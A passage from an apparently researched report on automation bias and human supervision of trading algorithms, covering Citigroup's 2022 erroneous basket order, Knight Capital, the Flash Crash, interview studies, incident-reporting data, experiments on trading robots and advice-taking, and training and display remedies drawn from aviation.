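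The trader typed in the wrong box by mistake, then checked the result. The field the trader looked at relied on an index price from an outside data feed. That feed was unavailable that morning, so the system used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader had expected 58 million, and a minus sign may not have looked odd on a sale. Several other fields on the screen showed the order's actual total, but the trader did not check them.

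At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, so reading them all would have meant going through about 40 screens. Traders could not override 65 of the warnings, known as "hard blocks", according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms. The rest were "soft blocks", which the trader could dismiss all at once with one click, without scrolling down.

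The trader did so. A warning about the basket's total value would have been the most useful, but the missing data had affected that one too. It was at the bottom of the list and read only that the system could not find the value.

The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation pop-up that showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion. This was more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended to sell.

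### What the automatic controls stopped

The orders went to an algorithm that would spread the sales over the day. Automatic controls stopped most of the basket, some before trading began and some during it.

| Stage | Value stopped | Orders remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | None | 349, worth $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on single orders | $248 billion | 291, worth $196 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | $7 billion | 284, worth $189 billion |
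| Suspensions during trading | $163 billion | 42, worth $24.6 billion |

The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the rest. That was 0.3% of the basket, but 24 times the amount the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, but the London desk had none. London's hard block on single orders allowed anything up to $2 billion, which the FCA judged too high to be effective. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved beyond a set threshold after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it.

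### Three groups who could have noticed

Two teams were supposed to catch mistakes like this as they happened. The team that monitored algorithms for the firm's own desks was on leave, and at 8:48, eight minutes before the pop-up, it had handed its work to a desk that normally dealt with outside clients. Within six seconds of the orders reaching the algorithm, the monitoring screen showed 284 alerts about orders that were too large. The desk did not raise the alarm. Its staff noticed that European markets were falling, and clients were asking them why. They called other trading desks and searched the news for the reason, but at first they did not connect the fall with an order from their own firm.

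The other team monitored for disorderly trading, but its system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the client desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had canceled the orders. When nobody replied, they followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake partly by luck, after opening a separate risk system at 9:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The system should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion in shares, which would gain if prices rose. Instead it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing rapidly. The trader went back to the order, found the error, and canceled the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts. The risk system helped because it measured the desk's actual position independently of the field that had misled the trader earlier.

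### Why the trader dismissed the warnings

Automation bias explains one part of the trader's behavior reasonably well. The trader accepted a wrong number from one field even though other fields on the screen contradicted it, which is close to a commission error. The fit is imperfect because the field displayed a value rather than a recommendation. The number also matched what the trader already believed, so the trader may have been looking for confirmation more than deferring to a machine.

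Dismissing the warnings was the opposite problem, because the trader gave too little weight to warnings that were right. In November 2020, a trader on the same kind of desk closed the same kind of pop-up and sent out orders with the wrong price limits. That trader said afterwards that traders frequently saw the pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. This suggests why the warnings were dismissed, since people learn to click past a warning that usually means nothing. Internal auditors had also found in 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether such overrides were appropriate.

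Even so, reading some of the warnings would have been worthwhile. Even if only one pop-up in 10,000 signaled a $48 million mistake like this one, and reading a few lines caught it half the time, those few seconds of reading would save an average of $2,400 per pop-up. Most of the 711 warnings concerned single orders above $50 million or orders that were very large compared with the share's usual trading. The average order in the intended basket would have been about $166,000, so even one of these lines should have looked absurd.

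### A silent alarm in 2021

The Prudential Regulation Authority also described a less famous failure at Citigroup that fits an omission error better than any of the three large cases. In May 2021 a client sent the firm an order for algorithmic execution, and the firm's router began generating the same order repeatedly, about 600 times a second. The exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m. Citigroup's technology staff stopped the router by 2:45, by which time it had generated 1,066,493 child orders. That many orders would take about half an hour to generate, so the fault had probably been running for more than ten minutes when the exchange noticed it.

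Citigroup had an automatic check for duplicate orders. In January it had asked its technologists to turn off some checks in the router that another system was already performing, and a software bug turned off the duplicate check as well. The staff who monitored the algorithm received no notification and did not identify the problem. Someone outside the firm noticed it instead, which illustrates Bainbridge's question about who would notice when an alarm stopped working.

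This was probably an omission error, but the Authority did not report what the monitoring staff could see besides the alarm. They should have noticed the count of orders rising if their screens showed it, but with only the alarm, even a perfectly attentive person would have missed the fault.

This incident, the pop-up in November 2020 and a failure in May 2018 became public only because the larger incident in 2022 led to an investigation. In the 2018 failure, staff overlooked an alert about a rejected sale until the market had closed, and the mistake cost $2.7 million. Other firms have presumably had similar failures that no regulator has published.

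### Comparing the cases

| Case | Cause | Visible signs | Time to intervene | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code on one server | 97 emails before the open; large unexplained positions from the open | About 45 minutes after the open | Knight's staff; the SEC did not explain how |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Disputed; a large sale without a price limit in a weak market | Falling prices; disappearing buy orders | About 13 minutes, though the last part of the fall was much faster | Probably a five-second automatic pause |
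| Citigroup, 2022 | Typing error; missing price data; no limit on the whole basket | 711 warnings; a correct total in the final pop-up; 284 alerts | About 14 minutes of trading | Automatic controls for most of it, then the trader |

Each of these events lasted long enough for people to respond. The programs traded too fast for anyone to check individual orders, but people could see that something was wrong without checking them. Knight's staff saw the positions at once, and any trader watching the E-mini could see its price. At Citigroup, the information was on several screens, but the staff who had it did not recognize what it meant.

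The three cases offer little evidence that traders simply trusted a machine and stopped looking. Knight's staff looked for the fault but could not find it. Citigroup's trader looked at one wrong number and dismissed hundreds of correct warnings. The evidence from 2010 does not show whether the seller's staff were looking. The clearest sign of reliance on automation is that Knight had no automatic stop for its router and Citigroup's London desk had no limit on the size of a basket. Both firms therefore depended on a person noticing the problem in time.

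Regulators know which failure occurred when they decide which control was missing, so their findings are as prone to hindsight bias as accident reports. The SEC pointed out that a simple second check of the eight servers could have prevented Knight's losses, but a firm with hundreds of procedures cannot know in advance which one will matter. The criticism of Citigroup is harder to dismiss as hindsight, because its New York desk had been using the missing block for nine years and the Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly told the firm that its trading controls were too weak. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the Authority, the Citigroup case was the Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

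## Interviews and experiments with people who run trading algorithms

Enforcement orders contain little about how a trading firm's staff supervise algorithms on an ordinary day. Sociologists have tried to find out by interviewing traders and spending time in their offices, while economists have put volunteers in charge of simple trading programs.

### An algorithm that nobody could watch

In *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, Min and Borch (2022) drew on 189 interviews that they and their colleagues conducted at 141 institutions. They also closely studied Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that trades futures at high speed with its own money. The firm relies on machine learning, in which a program works out trading rules from data instead of following rules a person has written. Min and Borch interviewed 18 of its staff, observed meetings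 and read internal incident reports.

Nobody at an algorithmic trading firm approves individual orders. Staff watch live data on the market, the orders waiting at the exchange and the risk the firm is carrying. Firms normally test a strategy on past data, then gradually increase the amount it trades. Staff routinely press the kill switch if losses become excessive.

In February 2017, Tyler Capital pressed it for a different reason. A ship dragging its anchor had cut both of the Atlantic cables that connected the firm to its trading program, although the network provider had placed them far apart as a precaution. The program kept trading because it ran on a server next to the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers in Illinois, but the staff in London could no longer follow its orders closely.

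An automatic alert reported the lost connection. The head of trading took charge, switched to a slower monitoring tool provided by the exchange, and worked with engineers and the network provider to find the cause. He decided the slower tool was not good enough and stopped the program. The connection returned about 12 hours later, and the staff then checked the whole system and every order.

These supervisors stopped the machine because they couldn't watch it properly, even though its trading was unaffected. But they learned of the problem from an alert, so the incident doesn't show how well they notice silent failures, such as a screen frozen on plausible figures, which would be harder to spot.

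They also took almost 30 minutes to press the switch, while Knight Capital's disaster lasted 45 minutes. Min and Borch expect most firms to react much faster to a critical failure, but they conclude that careful staff need automatic safeguards as well.

In autumn 2018 the firm hired American lawyers to simulate a disaster and then question the firm as a regulator would. In the scenario, several failures made the program's strategies interact and build up huge positions while the usual monitoring was faulty. Staff had to relax some controls to make this possible. The lawyers judged the firm's protections "extremely strong", but it still tightened some monitoring procedures. The exercise tested the program's safeguards and the firm's ability to explain itself, but not how quickly an unsuspecting employee would notice a fault.

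Tyler Capital allowed Min and Borch to name it, probably in part because it wanted to set a standard for the industry. Min and Borch checked staff accounts against documents and their own observations, and concluded that the firm's commitment was genuine. They also think it has gone further than most trading firms, so its practices show what careful supervisors can do rather than what is usual among traders.

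### Safe firms in an unsafe market

Min and Borch use two theories that seem to contradict each other. One is normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after studying the near-meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that have both complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways operators did not expect and cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one part's output feeds straight into the next, which leaves little time to intervene.

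American shares trade on 13 national exchanges and more than 40 other venues, and the fastest algorithms respond to new orders within microseconds. One firm's mistake can therefore change what thousands of other programs do before anyone notices it. Min and Borch cite estimates of about 14 small flash crashes on an average trading day, most of them largely unnoticed.

Researchers who study high-reliability organizations are more optimistic. They found similar habits on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and in other dangerous operations that have few accidents. People there look for small failures, distrust simple explanations and stay close to daily operations. They prepare to recover from surprises and let whoever knows most about a problem take charge. Min and Borch see these habits in Tyler Capital's response to the cut cables, where the head of trading led rather than the machine-learning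 experts.

They conclude that trading firms can learn from such organizations, but that careful firms will not necessarily make the market safe. For example, many firms compare the fast data they buy from an exchange with the slower public data, and stop trading if the two differ. During the 2010 crash, the New York Stock Exchange's public data for some shares fell more than 20 seconds behind. Programs at many firms detected the mismatch and withdrew, which left fewer buyers in a falling market. Each firm was right to distrust its data, but their combined withdrawal may have made the crash worse. Official investigators did not think these pauses were a dominant cause, though later researchers gave them more weight.

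The argument about markets is easier to support than the argument about firms. Min and Borch describe one careful firm in detail but do not compare it with a matched group of less careful firms, so they cannot show how many accidents its habits prevent. Their account does show that a supervisor may notice a problem, respond sensibly, and still have no way of knowing how the response will affect everyone else.

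### The discipline of leaving an algorithm alone

Borch and Lange (2017), in *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity*, used interviews, observation and how-to books to study what high-frequency trading demands of traders. Traders can become attached to their algorithms, and they need discipline to keep their emotions from interfering with the algorithms, which supporters often present as more rational and less emotional than human traders. E. P. Chan, who writes about algorithmic trading, advises that it is "seldom a good idea to manually override a model", however dangerous the market looks.

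This can be good advice, because a profitable strategy still loses often. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program makes money on 55% of days, with each day independent of the others. In a year of 250 trading days, it has a more than 90% chance of at least one run of five losing days. A trader who shut it down after such a run would probably be stopping a program that was working properly.

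A disciplined trader and a complacent one can look the same, since both leave the machine alone. The disciplined trader, however, keeps checking whether the program is working and has some idea of when to step in. For example, a takeover rumor might put a share outside the conditions the program was built for. The disciplined trader might then widen the program's bid-ask spread or stop it quoting, while the complacent trader might not have noticed the rumor.

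Beverungen and Lange (2018), in *Cognition in High-frequency Trading*, argue that traders develop ways of staying aware that allow for the limits of conscious attention. They also argue that trading algorithms are necessarily "stupid", which limits how far firms can automate a market. On this view, experienced traders know they cannot follow each order, so they look for signs that the program no longer suits the market. Interviews can establish that traders think about their work this way, but not how often they miss these signs.

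The rule against interfering also makes errors harder to count. If a trader notices an odd pattern but decides to leave the program alone, the trading records will look much the same as if nobody had noticed it.

### When nobody wrote the rules

Traders can supervise a program more easily if they know what it is meant to do. If a program is meant to buy when many other buy orders are arriving but sells instead, the trader knows that something is wrong or that another rule is involved. A machine-learning program may have no rule that anyone can state in a sentence, so an unexpected sale could be a fault or a response to a pattern that people have missed.

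In *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading*, Borch (2022) used 213 interviews to compare trading systems that follow rules written by people with systems that produce their own rules through machine learning. He found that people who use some kinds of machine learning lack insight into how and why the system produces its trading rules. The risks also change, especially when market conditions shift dramatically. A program that learned from calm markets may have learned little about crises, and its supervisors may not be able to predict what it will do in one.

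Borch describes this as a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of delegating a decision to someone who knows more about it than you do. An investor has this problem with a fund manager, who may also have different goals. An algorithm can optimize for something other than what its owner wanted, even though it has no ambitions of its own, and a supervisor who does not understand its rules will find the difference harder to spot. This is close to Bainbridge's "impossible task" of checking a computer's decisions, except that here the supervisor also does not know the criteria.

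*The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on 182 interviews, including 45 with people applying machine learning to investment, trading or risk management. It reaches the related conclusion that firms adopt these models to reduce uncertainty about markets, but the models introduce a new and deeper uncertainty. Hansen also worked on the interviews that Min and Borch used, so these studies probably share many interviewees and should not count as separate confirmations. Borch has since expanded this work into a book, which the University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026) describes as an inside look at systems that are becoming opaque even to their designers.

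Some practitioners are less worried. The risk chief of the investment manager Man AHL argues in *Robo traders not so different from us, says Man AHL risk chief* that monitoring machine-learning programs is much like monitoring human portfolio managers, and that a supervisor has to get to know them. A manager cannot see inside a human trader's head either, but can still set limits on losses and positions and ask questions when the trader does something unusual.

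This comparison works well for limits, because a position can be too large whatever the reason for it, but less well for diagnosis. A human trader can usually give a reason for a trade, though sometimes a bad one, and is unlikely to send thousands of orders while the manager is asking about it. The interviews show that supervisors of machine-learning systems know less about why their programs trade as they do than supervisors of other programs do. Testing whether they also miss more failures would require giving the same fault to supervisors of both kinds of program.

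### What went wrong at an energy trading firm

Incident reports let researchers count mistakes instead of asking people about them. For *Human factors in financial trading*, Leaver and Reader (2016) set up a voluntary reporting system at a large energy trading firm, similar in purpose to the one NASA runs for pilots. Staff filed about 750 usable reports in two years, equal to about 1% of the firm's transactions. In 70% of them, someone or something caught the error before it did harm.

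Leaver read every report and assigned it to one or more of six categories. Reader independently coded half of them.

| Category | Share of incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse | 61% | Typing an extra digit in a price |
| Situation awareness | 51% | Swapping the price and the volume of a trade |
| Teamwork | 40% | Two people entering the same data |
| Computer systems and their use | 23% | A system failing to report in time that a trader had passed a limit |
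| Leadership | 14% | Not entering trades on the day they were made |
| Decision making | 4% | Giving too little weight to a credit report |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many incidents had several causes. About a quarter of all incidents involved mistyped entries, or "fat finger" errors, which usually did little damage because other staff or automatic checks caught them. Incidents that combined poor situation awareness with poor teamwork were the most likely to end in an actual failure.

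The two coders agreed well on the broad categories, scoring 0.78 overall on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their score for decision making was only 0.49. In an earlier trial, 19 of the firm's trading staff coded 20 incidents after 90 minutes of training. They also agreed closely on the categories (0.84) but much less on the specific problems within them (0.45).

The coders could agree with each other and still be wrong. "Attention" was the most common specific problem, appearing in 28% of incidents. If a trader misses that two numbers are swapped, both coders may blame poor attention without any record of where the trader was looking. Dekker and Hollnagel would say this relabels the error instead of explaining it.

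The coding scheme has no category for a supervisor missing an algorithm's failure. The closest is "system detection", which covers controls that did not work properly and appeared in 40 incidents, about 5% of the total. Some of these may have been omission errors, but the category records only the system's failure, not whether people could have noticed it. Most of the firm's work also differed from supervising an algorithm, because it made about 37,500 transactions a year, or roughly 150 per working day, which people can enter and check one at a time.

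These reports have the same gaps as pilots' reports. Staff may also have been more willing to report a typing mistake than a bad decision, which probably helps explain why decision making hardly appears in them.

*Near misses in financial trading* (Leaver, Griffiths and Reader, 2018) used the same reporting system to examine 1,000 errors that staff or systems caught in time. Teamwork helped to prevent harm in 65% of cases and situation awareness in 46%. Teamwork looks much more effective here than in the simulator results, where a second pilot did little to reduce automation bias. Part of the difference is that near misses include only errors that were caught, so they can't show how often a second person failed to help. But colleagues at a trading firm may also be better placed to catch errors, since a back-office employee can compare the computer record with the original deal sheet, while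 two pilots often depend on the same warning.

### Students in charge of trading robots

In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which people could launch their own trading programs while still trading by hand. They recruited 137 participants in Australia and divided them into 17 markets of eight or nine people. Everyone started with cash and shares in an imaginary company and could trade for 15 periods of a few minutes each.

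Participants could work out exactly what a share was worth, because it paid an average dividend of 50 cents at the end of each period and nothing after the last one. Its value therefore started at $7.50 and fell by 50 cents each period. Even so, people in markets like this usually pay far too much in the middle of the game, and the price collapses towards the end.

A "maker" robot displayed a standing offer to buy or sell at a price its owner had chosen. A "taker" robot waited until someone else offered a good enough price, then accepted it. Supervising a robot mainly meant keeping its price up to date. Buying at $7 made sense in the first period, but a robot still set to that price in the fifth, when a share was worth $5.50, would have overpaid by up to $1.50.

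Asparouhova and colleagues expected robots to improve prices, because people would have to think ahead when choosing instructions. They also expected the greatest improvement when people could not stop a robot once it was running, but neither prediction was correct.

| Condition | Robots launched per period | Average gap between price and true value |
|---|---|---|
| Trading by hand only | None | $1.79 |
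| Robots that people could stop at any time | 11.2 | $1.72 |
| Robots that people could not stop during a period | 4.7 | $2.09 |
| The same, with a penalty for not launching one | 8.0 | $1.61 |

None of the differences in the last column was statistically significant, but the experiment had too few markets to rule out a modest effect. For robots that people could stop, a rough confidence interval runs from a 43-cent reduction in the gap to a 29-cent increase, so these robots may have reduced mispricing by as much as a quarter or made it somewhat worse.

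Until about the tenth period, the gap between the best buying and selling prices was wider in markets with robots. Sudden jumps and falls in price were also more common in these markets early on, although the increase was statistically clear only where participants had to launch a robot or pay a penalty. Trades that involved an order placed by hand were less likely to be part of a sudden fall. People may have steadied the market by trading manually, or they may have preferred to do so when it was already calm.

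The participants kept managing their robots after launching them. Those who could stop a robot launched 11.2 per period in each market and stopped 9.4, or about 84%. (The paper's figure is about a third because it divides the number stopped by the number of orders the robots sent.) In one market, participants launched 35 robots in the first period but had only five running at any time.

Participants intervened far more than the fieldwork suggests professionals usually do, and their interventions did not bring prices closer to their true value. They were learning a new tool in a session of about an hour, with little else to do but trade, so the results are weak evidence about complacency.

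Average earnings could not differ much between the conditions, because one participant's trading profit was another's loss. Within the robot markets, participants who launched more robots earned more when the researchers controlled for the share of their trading done by robots. Those who left a larger share of their trading to robots earned less. The most successful participants therefore seem to have combined robots with trading by hand. But Asparouhova and colleagues did not assign participants to use robots heavily, and people who understood the market better might have been good at both. These measures also explained only about 9% of the differences in earnings.

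The robots always followed their owners' instructions. A participant could choose a bad price or leave a robot running for too long, but never had to detect a malfunction.

### Rejecting good advice

A trading robot acts on instructions, whereas an advisory program makes suggestions, which people often refuse when they should not. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on forecasts made by either a statistical model or a person. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen some of its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

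Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found a similar reluctance among people forecasting share prices. They gave participants identical advice but said it came from either a human expert or a statistical method. Participants changed their own forecasts less when they thought it came from the statistical method.

Other experiments have found the reverse. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less, which made them less accurate. Germann and Merkle (2023) let young adults invest with a human fund manager or an algorithm and found no general aversion to the algorithm. Participants cared about returns, and mistakes did not make them lose confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in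 the human manager.

One reason for the conflict is that Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw a model make mistakes and then turned against it, while Logg and colleagues' participants generally received advice without seeing a record of errors. But this difference cannot explain Germann and Merkle's results, because their investors did see the algorithm perform badly at times. Investors may expect everyone to lose money sometimes, and so judge a machine's losses less harshly.

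People also like to keep some control. In later experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that participants were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Traders who make small changes to a program's settings may likewise be seeking reassurance.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies where staff could change a computer's figures. Large changes tended to improve the forecasts, probably because staff made them when they knew something the computer did not, such as a planned promotion. Small changes often made the forecasts worse. The evidence comes from supply chains rather than trading, but unlike most experiments on algorithmic advice, it concerns professionals doing their normal work.

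Robo-advisers, programs that recommend or manage investments for ordinary customers, help some people more than others. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied customers of an Indian brokerage who began using one. Customers who had owned fewer than five different shares spread their money more widely and did better afterwards, while those who had owned more than ten traded more but did no better on average. Customers also logged in to their accounts more often after adopting the tool, so by that measure automation came with more attention.

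### How one person can rely on a program too much and too little

A person who cannot tell a program's good advice from its bad advice can trust the program too much at some times and too little at others.

Suppose a program predicts whether a share will rise or fall and is right 80% of the time. A trader receives 100 predictions, rejects 25 of them on instinct and does the opposite. If the trader cannot tell which predictions are wrong, the results will be as follows.

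| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trader follows it | 60 | 15 |
| Trader rejects it | 20 | 5 |

The trader has rejected 20 correct predictions and followed 15 wrong ones, and so is right 65 times instead of 80. A trader who trusted the program more would make more correct decisions but also follow more wrong predictions, and trusting it less would do the opposite. The trader can reduce both errors only by getting better at recognizing which predictions are wrong. Rejecting predictions improves the trader's results only if more than half of the rejected ones are wrong.

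This is why how often people follow advice is not very informative by itself. The students in Skitka's study, for example, underrated their aid in general but still followed most of its wrong recommendations.

Recent experience can make traders trust a program too little or too much. A trader who has just watched a program lose money may reject its next sound recommendation because the loss is still vivid. After a quiet year, the same trader may accept a bad recommendation without checking it. Effort also matters. Rejecting a forecast takes no effort if the trader already has an opinion, but checking hundreds of small orders takes time, so people may be skeptical of a program's predictions while hardly looking at how it carries out their trades.

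### Advice from language models

Language models can explain their recommendations in fluent prose, which could help people judge the advice or just make it more persuasive. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had 64 people discuss investments with advisers based on such models. The models often did as well as human advisers at finding out what a person wanted, but sometimes struggled when the person's wishes conflicted. A model that got those wishes wrong could steer the person towards unsuitable investments.

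The participants judged the advice poorly. They trusted advisers with outgoing personalities more and were more satisfied with them, even though those advisers gave worse recommendations. Newer models may give better advice, but people who judge an adviser by its manner will still have trouble noticing when it is wrong.

The advice can also be wrong in ways that are hard for a customer to see. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased Echoes*, tested the portfolios that language models recommended to private investors. The portfolios were riskier in several ways, including being concentrated in certain countries and industries and following recent trends. Each company in such a portfolio may look sensible, so an investor who checks them one by one may miss that they could all fall together.

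These studies concern private investors making occasional decisions, often with small or imaginary stakes. Professional traders have more knowledge to check the advice against, but they may also receive far more advice.

### The experiment that traders have not faced here

None of these studies measured how often professional traders notice a planted algorithm failure, so there is no figure for traders to compare with the pilots' results from the cockpit studies. The fieldwork involved professionals, but the researchers planted no failures. The experiments on robots and advice were controlled, but they mostly tested students and the public, and the robots worked correctly.

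A comparable test would ask professional traders to supervise several execution algorithms in a simulated market while answering client messages. One algorithm would begin buying twice its permitted share of the volume, with no alarm and a normal-looking progress bar. Another screen would show the correct figure. A second group would face the same failure without client messages, to show how much the competing work mattered.

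Researchers would need to record when each trader opened the screen with the correct figure and when they stopped the algorithm. This would distinguish traders who never looked at the figure from those who looked but did nothing, perhaps because they misread it. But traders also learn not to interfere with a program too readily, so researchers would have to ask them straight after the session whether they had noticed the excess buying and deliberately let it continue.

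## How well the remedies work in cockpits and trading firms

Regulators require several untested remedies and seldom require the ones that did best in experiments. Nearly all the experiments used simulated cockpits or control rooms. In trading, the evidence comes mostly from failures and inspections, which show what controls were missing but not how much each one helps.

### Practice, warnings and planned failures

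Alberdi (2009) describes a widespread tendency to blame complacency and prescribe training when a supervisor misses a failure, and argues that this is too simplistic. Experiments suggest that the content of training matters more than its length.

Practice could help if people neglect a machine because their other tasks take up all their attention. Someone who can steer almost without thinking has more attention left for the gauges. But practice gives people no reason to doubt the machine, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. In one experiment, even 60 minutes of practice did not reduce it.

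Warnings do slightly better. Skitka's experiment comparing students working alone and in pairs also tested three sets of instructions. One group learned that they could check the aid's directives, and a second learned that they had to. The third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong directives, respectively, and only the third group did clearly better than the others. None of the instructions reduced omission errors.

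For half the participants, the aid also displayed the word "Verify" with every directive, but this had no effect. The word appeared with both right and wrong directives, so it did not help participants tell which ones to doubt, and it could not appear when the aid missed an event and displayed nothing.

The 2010 review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result suggests they can reduce it. The best-informed group still followed 43% of the wrong directives, but the group with ordinary instructions followed 64%.

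Letting people experience a failure works better than telling them about one. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, taught engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and listed the steps to repair it. Participants could check the tank levels and gas flows themselves, but each reading required a mouse click and disappeared after ten seconds, so the computer recorded what they had checked. All of them knew the aid could fail, and for half of them it failed to report two of the ten faults during training.

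In the test that followed, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the participants who had only heard about failures, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. Judging from the percentages, each group had only about ten people, but chance would rarely produce so large a difference. The participants who had experienced failures also checked more often when there was no alarm, at 19 clicks a minute compared with 14.

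When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well, apparently because the other group had learned the same lesson from the first missed fault. Planned failures in training would let pilots and traders experience their first automation failure where it does no harm.

But the lesson did not carry over to other kinds of failure. At the end of the test the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of participants ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. About a fifth of these participants had looked at all the readings needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, participants who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check more when the aid was silent. A pilot who has practiced with an autothrottle that silently stops holding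 speed might therefore still accept a wrong landing speed from the computer, so training would have to include each type of failure.

Bahner and colleagues trained and tested people on the same day, so their experiment cannot show whether the effect would last for the months between an airline pilot's simulator sessions. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and found that bad experiences affected people more than good ones. That is encouraging for training, because one memorable failure may affect people more than many hours without a failure.

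### Accountability and a second pair of eyes

Having to justify their decisions should give people a reason to check a machine's advice. In an experiment with 181 students, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. But when Mosier and colleagues tested airline pilots, imposed accountability did not significantly change their performance. Students have little at stake in a laboratory, so expecting to explain themselves may change their behavior more than it changes pilots'.

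Financial regulators rely on accountability anyway. The chief executive of an American broker with direct access to a market must certify the firm's controls every year. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reports that the regulator used attestations with two firms after its 2025 review of trading firms. An attestation is a formal statement of what a firm has done or will do. A manager who has to sign such a statement may well get a missing control built, but there is no evidence that the signature makes the people watching trading screens more alert.

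Both industries also rely on a second person, although student pairs and professional crews both still showed automation bias in the simulator. Airlines train pilots in crew resource management, which Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe as a way to ensure that teams use everything they have, including each other's opinions and abilities. The industry developed it around 1980, after investigators had found crews at fault in accidents. This training can make a junior pilot more willing to say that the speed is low, but the pilot has to notice it first.

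European trading rules similarly require both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk function to monitor it in real time. This is most useful if the two look at different information, since a second copy of the trader's screen would add very little. For example, risk staff who calculate the firm's position from the exchange's records can catch an error that also appears on the trader's screen.

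### Regular manual flying

Flying by hand is meant to preserve the skill a pilot needs after noticing a failure. Pilots with more recent practice fly more accurately, but studies so far do not show that practice is the reason. An airline could find out by assigning extra hand-flying to half its pilots and testing everyone a year later.

The FAA has encouraged airlines since 2013 to include more manual flying in training and normal operations. The binding rule on recent takeoffs and landings is much weaker. Gan and Gan compare it with the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming. Operators also practice specified abnormal events every year, which is closer to what pilots need if their skill at diagnosing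 problems fades faster than their skill at controlling the aircraft. American airlines have had to train pilots for some abnormal events since 2019, including flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings.

An organization has to start rebuilding its skills before a failure occurs. In Gan and Gan's example, people lose 10% of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, so an organization that must never fall below a given level has to start about 37% above it.

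### Showing uncertainty, and giving information instead of commands

Pilots usually know, at best, how reliable an aid is overall, which does not help them decide whether to follow it in a particular case. Suppose an aid is right in 98% of easy cases and 62% of hard ones, and the two are equally common, so it is right 80% of the time overall. A pilot who would be right 75% of the time in both kinds of case without help should follow the aid in the easy cases and ignore it in the hard ones. That would make the pilot right about 87% of the time, but it is possible only if the aid shows which kind of case the pilot is facing.

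McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display of an automated aid's confidence with 30 instructor pilots. Each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid for detecting and handling ice. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence, continually updated. Those who saw its confidence stalled significantly less often and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it was not working, so the display may have helped even after they had made a mistake.

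This is the best result for any change to a display, but it depends on the machine detecting when it is unreliable. The faulty altimeter on the Turkish aircraft near Amsterdam registered no fault, so a confidence display based on its own checks would have reassured the pilots. Showing uncertainty helps with hard cases that designers anticipated, but much less with failures that the machine cannot detect.

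Giving pilots information instead of commands leaves the choice of action to them. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, wrong advice was particularly harmful when it came as a command or when the icing condition was unfamiliar. They suggested that designers should prefer information displays unless they can assume perfect reliability. McGuirl and Sarter did not find the same advantage, so this design choice is reasonable but unproven.

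Pilots sometimes have to follow a command because there is no time to think. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed the system's command to descend. The system told the other crew to climb, but they followed a controller's instruction to descend. International procedures now make clear that pilots should follow the system even if a controller contradicts it. The system has better information than the controller, and its two commands work only if both crews obey them.

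### Alarms and the cost of false ones

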